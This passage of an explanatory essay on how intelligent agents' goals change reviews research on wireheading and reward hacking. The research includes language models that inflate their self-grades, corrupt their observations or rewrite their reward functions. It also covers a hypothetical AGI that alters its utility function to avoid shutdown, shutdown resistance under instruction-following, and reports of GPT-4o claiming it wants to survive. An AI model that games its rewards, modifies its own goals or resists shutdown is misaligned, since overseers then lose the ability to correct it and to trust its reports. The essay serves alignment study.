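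Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting which actions the agent may take. For every state that an action might lead to, the agent predicts both the reward its sensor will report and the reward the true utility function would give, given its current beliefs. It may take the action only if the two predictions match. The rigged sensor is certain to report +1, but the agent thinks there is only a one-third chance that the true reward for losing is +1, so it may not carry out the plan. Losing without rigging the sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

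The rule still allows learning. Everitt and Hutter compare it to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

Herd and colleagues credit this rule to the other 2016 paper and describe it as a ban on any action that "should produce an expected change in the world model". Such a ban could prevent the agent from planning a chess move. The actual rule constrains only what the agent expects to believe about the true utility function, so the agent can still plan changes to the chessboard.

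Everitt and Hutter tried the rule in a toy simulation with 20 states. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state with a sensor rigged to report the maximum reward. Under most settings, an agent constrained by the rule could choose only states with an accurate sensor. Their proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and designers would need to identify some states in which the sensor is definitely accurate. The rule also doesn't stop someone else from tampering with the agent's sensor.

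### Tests with language models

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, control over their own reward. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. In the first condition, an external measure of quality set the reward. In the second, the models also graded themselves, but the grades had no effect. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

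When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external grading, both were about 0.20. The gap between Llama's grades and its accuracy was about 0.92 when its grades determined the reward and 0.55 when they did not. Overconfidence therefore accounts for more than half of the gap, and control over the reward for the remaining 0.37 or so. For film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but got 75% of the answers right.

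This set-up resembles the delusion box, because the model directly chooses the signal that sets its reward. But training reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward before, so high grades would become more common even in a model that never considered cheating. The self-grading reward also gave the models no reason to write good summaries. The experiment shows how strong the incentive is, but not that the models made the deliberate choice that Herd and colleagues describe.

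Other experiments did not give the model its reward so directly. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models in small grid worlds, including one about watering tomatoes in which the agent can corrupt its own observations. GPT-5 mini averaged 13.26 on the reward it could observe but only 3.41 on the hidden measure of real performance. Nobody had told it what the task was, so this gap is weak evidence that it intended to cheat. Denison and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the rate below 1% and notes that such training may not arise naturally. It also notes that further safety training did not eliminate the behaviour.

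*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) came closer to offering models the implant. Six models could repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, and in 18 of the 54 runs they were told to make themselves happier. Across all the runs, the prompts kept returning to values such as honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in a GPT-4o run that continued for 101 rounds. Stroganov examined the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The models also received no reward for becoming happier, so they had much less to gain than the hedonistic chess agent.

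### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

An agent might also change its goal because the change serves the goal it already has. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AGI that wants only to make paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and lets them check the change. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off.

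The same reasoning applies to bargaining. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. If both have made themselves like this, they both get nothing. An agent could also deter blackmailers by making itself hate giving in to them.

Miller and colleagues list three conditions that are likely to cover most cases in which an agent would deliberately change its own utility function: the agent expects the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. An AGI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to make such a change.

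This does not contradict Theorem 16, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's edits to itself have no direct effect on what it observes next. That assumption fails when others can read the agent's code and respond to it.

The paperclip example reveals a gap in the chapter's four kinds of goal change. The agent deliberately changes its motivation, but Herd and colleagues define hacking as a change that makes goals easier to satisfy. The new goal is probably harder to satisfy, since the agent now has to please its programmers as well. The category of deliberate changes in motivation therefore needs to include more than hacking.

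An experiment with coding agents is a mild example of such a change. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents started with different written values, such as openness or conservation, and some could revise them as they worked. In a preliminary reading, the revised values tended to become longer and more specific to the task. The range of average scores across the value sets fell to a third of what it was with fixed values. Revising values to suit the task did not always improve performance, since conservation agents got better but openness agents got worse.

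Miller and colleagues also question whether wireheading is a change of goal. If an agent tampers with the internal counter that tracks its progress, they think its goal was always to raise the number on the counter, and its designers were mistaken about that goal. This reasonably describes the hedonistic chess agent, but its effective goals have still changed, because it used to try to win at chess and no longer does.

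## Whether each remedy makes another risk worse

Herd and colleagues reach their dilemma about AGI design by an argument with four steps:

1. An AGI that keeps learning will change its concepts. If its goals are hard-wired, it will come to apply them differently, which is representation drift.
2. If value can spread by association, the agent comes to value many things directly. A change in one belief or concept then alters its behaviour less, so representation drift does less damage.
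3. The same spread lets the agent acquire goals that its designers never intended, which is motivation drift. Value can also attach to the idea of a new pleasure, or to a simulation that resembles the real thing, and this invites both kinds of hacking.
4. To block hacking, the agent has to predict the outcome of each option and judge it by fixed goals. This takes far more computation than using stored values, and it brings back the difficulty of defining those goals.

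| Risk | Hard-wired goals | Human-like motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Eliminated | Likely, because new things can acquire value |
| Representation drift | Possibly catastrophic | Much reduced, if learned values steady the agent |
| Motivation hacking | Reduced, if the agent judges predicted outcomes by its present goals | A serious risk |
| Representation hacking | Reduced, if no simulation can satisfy the goals | A serious risk, because value can spread to simulations |

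Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher cited in the chapter, asked how an AI could be clever enough to exterminate humanity but still treat smiley faces as proof of human happiness. Herd and colleagues answer that an AI cannot apply its full intelligence to a goal that people have coded by hand. Designers could let the AI interpret the goal, but its interpretation may then drift. Otherwise they have to specify everything themselves, which seems close to impossible for a goal like human happiness.

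The human-like design has only one advantage in the table, and it depends on the claim that learned values steady an agent.

### Losing a faith and keeping its values

The chapter borrows an example from Pärnpuu of a Christian who stops believing in God but still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor. Herd and colleagues suggest that the person first valued helping the poor as a means of following God's word and reaching heaven. Over time they came to value it for its own sake, so they still value it after losing their faith and find a new justification in moral philosophy or ordinary decency. People come to value money by the same process.

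Loosemore proposed a related design in which many concepts each have some influence on the agent's motivation, so that no single one can greatly change its behavior. Suppose an agent scores a plan by averaging 50 judgments, each between −1 and +1, and drugging people against their will scores −1 on all of them. If the agent then learns to count forced euphoria as happiness, one judgment flips to +1, but the average rises only to −0.96 and the agent still refuses. The same change would move the score from −1 to +1 for an agent whose only goal was happiness.

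But several judgments can depend on one concept. If 30 of the 50 depend on who counts as a person, and a change in that concept flips all 30, the average becomes +0.2 and the agent goes ahead. Many weak constraints protect well against unrelated errors but much less well against a change in a basic concept.

Herd and colleagues present the steadying effect as a hypothesis and do not test it. A simpler explanation may be that the former believer keeps helping the poor because it still feels good. In *The alignment stability problem* (2023), Herd suggests that people may keep their important goals only because they keep getting certain rewards, such as the dopamine released when they make someone happy. In that case, a designer would have to reproduce the reward as well as the learning. Herd worries that a mature AGI with such a reward might fill the universe with simulated happy people.

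Fasting would be a better test case because it brings no innate reward. If learned value is enough to keep people's goals stable, many people who leave a religion should still feel that fasting matters. If they stop fasting within a year but still give to charity, innate rewards are probably the main source of that stability.

People's values are also steady only within limits. Herd notes that people only have to keep their values for one fairly short lifetime. When a commenter on the 2023 post objected that sleeping five hours instead of eight could stop someone wanting to help others, Herd agreed and mentioned a friend who divorced after being treated for sleep apnoea. The friend said that he and his spouse had both been sad and angry people when they married, but that he no longer was.

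### A mixed design

The table has only two designs, but the chapter suggests a third, in which an agent chooses its thoughts by stored values and evaluates its actions by predicting their outcomes. Suppose using a stored value takes one unit of computation and making a prediction takes a thousand. An agent that considers 10,000 thoughts before each action would use about 10 million units if it evaluated everything by prediction, while the mixed agent would use 11,000. These figures are invented, but the mixed design will save a lot of computation whenever an agent thinks much more often than it acts.

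The mixed agent is still vulnerable in two ways. Its stored values determine which actions it evaluates, so it could avoid noticing that a plan is harmful, much as people avoid opening a bill. And if it has a lasting memory, saving a conclusion is effectively an action, because the agent changes itself by storing something that will guide its later behaviour. A careful version would therefore apply the resource-intensive check to anything the agent writes to memory, but the meaning of the goals used in that check could still drift.

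The human brain may combine fixed sources of reward with flexible learned values. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a view, based on Steven Byrnes's work, that one part of the brain learns from experience and another, mostly hard-wired, supplies the goals and reward signals that direct the learning. An AGI built this way could still suffer motivation drift, but its innate rewards would continually counteract the drift. The chapter's description of human-like motivation largely leaves out this effect.

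### Whether people would use great power well

Herd and colleagues favour the human model partly because they think most people are "(arguably) benevolent enough" to be trusted with nearly unlimited power. They argue that such people would probably make others much better off and would prevent disasters such as nuclear war. A commenter on the 2023 post disagreed, citing Stalin and the need for locks and police. Herd replied that Stalin was already unusual and probably grew crueller while competing for power, whereas an average person who faced no threats would become kinder.

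Herd defends this view in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Herd argues that past rulers feared being overthrown, needed other people's labour and got bad advice from flatterers, and that a ruler with a loyal and honest superintelligence would have none of these problems. If one powerful person gained such control, Herd gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good outcomes, and a 1–10% chance that the person would be truly horrible and produce equally horrible outcomes.

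Readers of a companion debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI* (2026), were not convinced. One argued that moral growth usually comes from hardship, and asked what would become of a three-year-old who got everything they asked for and faced only the difficulties they requested. Another pointed out that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. Herd accepted that social anxiety could matter and stressed how uncertain the whole question is. Herd would also prefer no superintelligence, or one that shares human values, to one that obeys a few people.

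Even if Herd is right about people, the conclusion may not apply to machines. The 2017 paper reasoned about a brain-like AGI as one would about a person, and Herd no longer thinks that approach is adequate for aligning it. Such an AGI probably won't have human social instincts, which are hard to reverse-engineer, and even people are not reliably good outside the society they are used to. That last point is hard to reconcile with Herd's optimism about an all-powerful ruler, who would be in stranger circumstances than anyone in history.

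### Whether a digital system can simply keep its goals

By contrast, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same values for millions of years. Digital error correction can preserve a description of those values almost perfectly, and copies in many places protect it from accidents.

This keeps the record of a goal intact, but the goal's meaning can still change, as when someone who wants to "protect pets" starts to count cows as pets. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AGI might store its values as people seem to, spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and that new experiences might then shift them. They therefore propose safeguards for the institution as a whole. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of an AI with the original values and tell it only what it needs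 to know. It could also brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer, or take a majority vote among systems with different backgrounds.

Voting works well against random drift. If each of five systems independently has a 10% chance of judging wrongly, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Voting doesn't help if all five learn the same physics and reinterpret "diamond" in the same mistaken way. A fresh copy has a similar weakness, since the briefing it needs may include the facts that changed the concept. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, as a last resort, an institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, or even halt technological progress.

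They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. That weakens the chapter's dilemma, because checks between agents can make up for flaws in any one agent's motivation system. However, the claim applies to well-funded institutions that already know how to align AGI, and the strictest safeguards work by giving up most of the learning that makes an AGI useful.

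Another proposed solution is value learning, in which an AGI treats human values as something it must keep learning about. A commenter told Herd that this more or less solves the stability problem, apart from complications caused by changes in human values. Herd replied that the AGI's interpretation of its central goal could still change, which is also the chapter's objection to "do what I mean". Value learning has an advantage over a fixed definition of happiness because people's complaints count as evidence that the agent has gone wrong, though this only helps while the agent still recognises them as complaints.

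Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has proposed a way to build the diamond maximiser that uses association instead of a definition. As Herd describes it in the 2023 post, the designers would use reinforcement learning to make the agent value diamonds, linking them to reward across many different tasks. Once the agent was clever enough to understand that its goals could change, it would try to protect them. Herd calls this "as good an answer as we've got", but thinks it will be tricky to ensure the agent has the right goals when it starts defending them.

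Anything trained on human preferences is likely to have several goals, and Herd also worries that such an agent might reduce them to one as it reflects and modifies itself. People don't seem to do this, but they have limited intelligence and little ability to edit their own minds. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd notes that Turner's argument only shows that at least the strongest goal should survive reflection. That would be enough for a diamond maximiser, but an agent meant to care about honesty, kindness and human freedom could lose two of those goals.

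### Herd's turn to instruction-following

Herd wrote in the 2023 post that the chapter laid out the problem without really proposing solutions. Herd suggested studying whether and how people keep their values stable, but conceded that the brain is not clearly the best model and that he chose it because it was familiar.

By May 2024, Herd preferred a different approach. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes an AGI whose central goal is to do what particular people tell it to, checking with them before it does anything important. Herd compares it to a good employee who suspects the boss needs a holiday but doesn't cancel a month of meetings without asking. Its owners could ask it how it would interpret various commands, and correct or retrain it as it became more capable. In a note added to the 2023 post in September 2024, Herd wrote that this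 approach would solve the stability problem, because people could monitor and correct changes in the AGI's values.

The chapter had called a similar idea only "moderately promising". Herd's later confidence comes partly from language models, which Herd estimates understand what people mean more than 90% of the time. It also depends on the assumption that AGI will take months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If progress were much faster, people would have little time to notice a mistake and correct it.

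Under this approach, rival people would control AGIs that can improve themselves. Herd describes this as a severe problem in its own right, and the table does not include it.

In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd became less confident that the approach would be easy. An AGI rewarded in training for completing its latest instruction has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change that instruction. If it is sent to fetch coffee, for example, it will fail if someone gives it another goal. Developers could make it care most about following future instructions, but then it would have a reason to avoid being shut down. Herd suggests a ranked list of priorities: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the current one. Herd admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack". These successive fixes are a small example of the chapter's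 main argument, since each correction creates the need for another.

"Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents" warns that outsiders might exploit an AI's definition of whom to obey. This warning has held up well, as people regularly find prompts that make language models ignore their rules. Herd points out that training an AGI more heavily to follow instructions could make it obey unauthorised ones too.

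Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI alignment, is more optimistic in a 2025 essay because he thinks an AI that follows instructions may not need exactly the right values, as an AI meant to run the world by its own values might. It mainly needs to reject dangerous actions in the situations it actually meets, and it could do that even with rather strange motives. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier that doesn't see as people do but is reliable enough to use. By this argument, some representation drift is tolerable as long as it doesn't change which actions the agent refuses. Carlsmith accepts that strange motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict.

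### Where language-model agents fall in the table

Herd and colleagues thought in 2018 that brain-like AGI might be available much sooner than AGI built on explicit logic. Agents based on language models, which fit neither category, came closest to AGI instead. They learn from huge amounts of human text and then from further training to be helpful and follow instructions.

These agents lack the protection against motivation drift that hard-wired goals would give them. An instruction in a prompt may be fixed, but the tendency to follow it comes from training. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as its abilities, so further learning could overwrite that training.

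Language models also lack the innate social rewards that may keep people's goals stable. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* (2025), Herd argues that a kind ten-year-old will probably become a decent adult because the brain's mechanisms for empathy keep working, whereas a language model is freer to reason its way to a new interpretation of its goals. Language models do learn many human concepts from their training text, and these might act like Loosemore's many weak constraints, but nobody has shown that they do.

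For now, most of these agents have some protection because their weights don't change while they work. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026) describes continual learning, learning that continues after release, as an ability language models largely don't have yet. In the 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan warned that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single model that stays the same.

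The drift experiments suggest that agents that save notes between tasks can already escape this protection. In the 2025 post on memory, Herd imagines an agent that concludes "people" includes some animals or AIs, and saves that conclusion. Its commitment to being helpful, harmless and honest towards people would then apply very differently. This is representation drift, as in the chapter's example of cows and pets.

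Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series that Herd co-wrote, extend the analysis to agents that learn at work. One part, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways their goals could change:

- An agent could adapt to whatever its job rewards, as people paid by the hour may become less honest about their hours. This is close to motivation drift.
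- It could reflect on its values and replace them with a simpler principle, as some people with ordinary moral views become utilitarians. This may start with a new interpretation and end with a new goal, so it crosses the chapter's categories.
- It could pick up values from other agents through a shared memory. The chapter doesn't consider this route, because it deals with one agent at a time.

The series also suggests that continual learning could let developers quickly retrain an agent that misbehaved in a new situation. If the agent kept its memories as readable text, developers could also check them for signs of drift.

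Herd's 2025 post on reasoning also complicates the chapter's case for model-based evaluation. In the 2018 chapter, the main protection against motivation hacking was that the agent would predict outcomes and judge them by its present goals. Herd now says that an agent moves from model-free to model-based thinking when it starts to reason about its goals, and he regards this as a danger. An agent that has followed instructions out of trained habit may ask why it does so and find no convincing answer. The earlier protection also depends on the agent knowing its present goals, and a language model may not know them.

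Herd had hoped that an agent would notice this risk and protect the goals it already had. The 2025 post calls that unlikely by default, because an agent that wants to make its priorities permanent will first want to be sure what they are. One commenter objected that people can question why they get thirsty but can't decide to stop being thirsty, and that training may fix instruction-following just as firmly in a language model. Herd replied that hunger strikers still feel hunger but act on a goal they adopted by reasoning. This shows that an adopted goal can override hunger, though few people ever go on hunger strike. Herd found no experiments that directly tested how reasoning about goals affects a model, only anecdotes, such as GPT-4o conversations in which the model began to claim it was conscious and wanted to survive.

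The 2026 series covers hacking in much less detail. A commenter found it strange that the series left out wireheading, when current models already often exploit flaws in their rewards. The reply was that wireheading did deserve a mention. An agent that learns at work doesn't necessarily have access to its own reward mechanism, but continual learning makes it more likely that someone will give it control of that mechanism, or that it will learn enough to take control itself.
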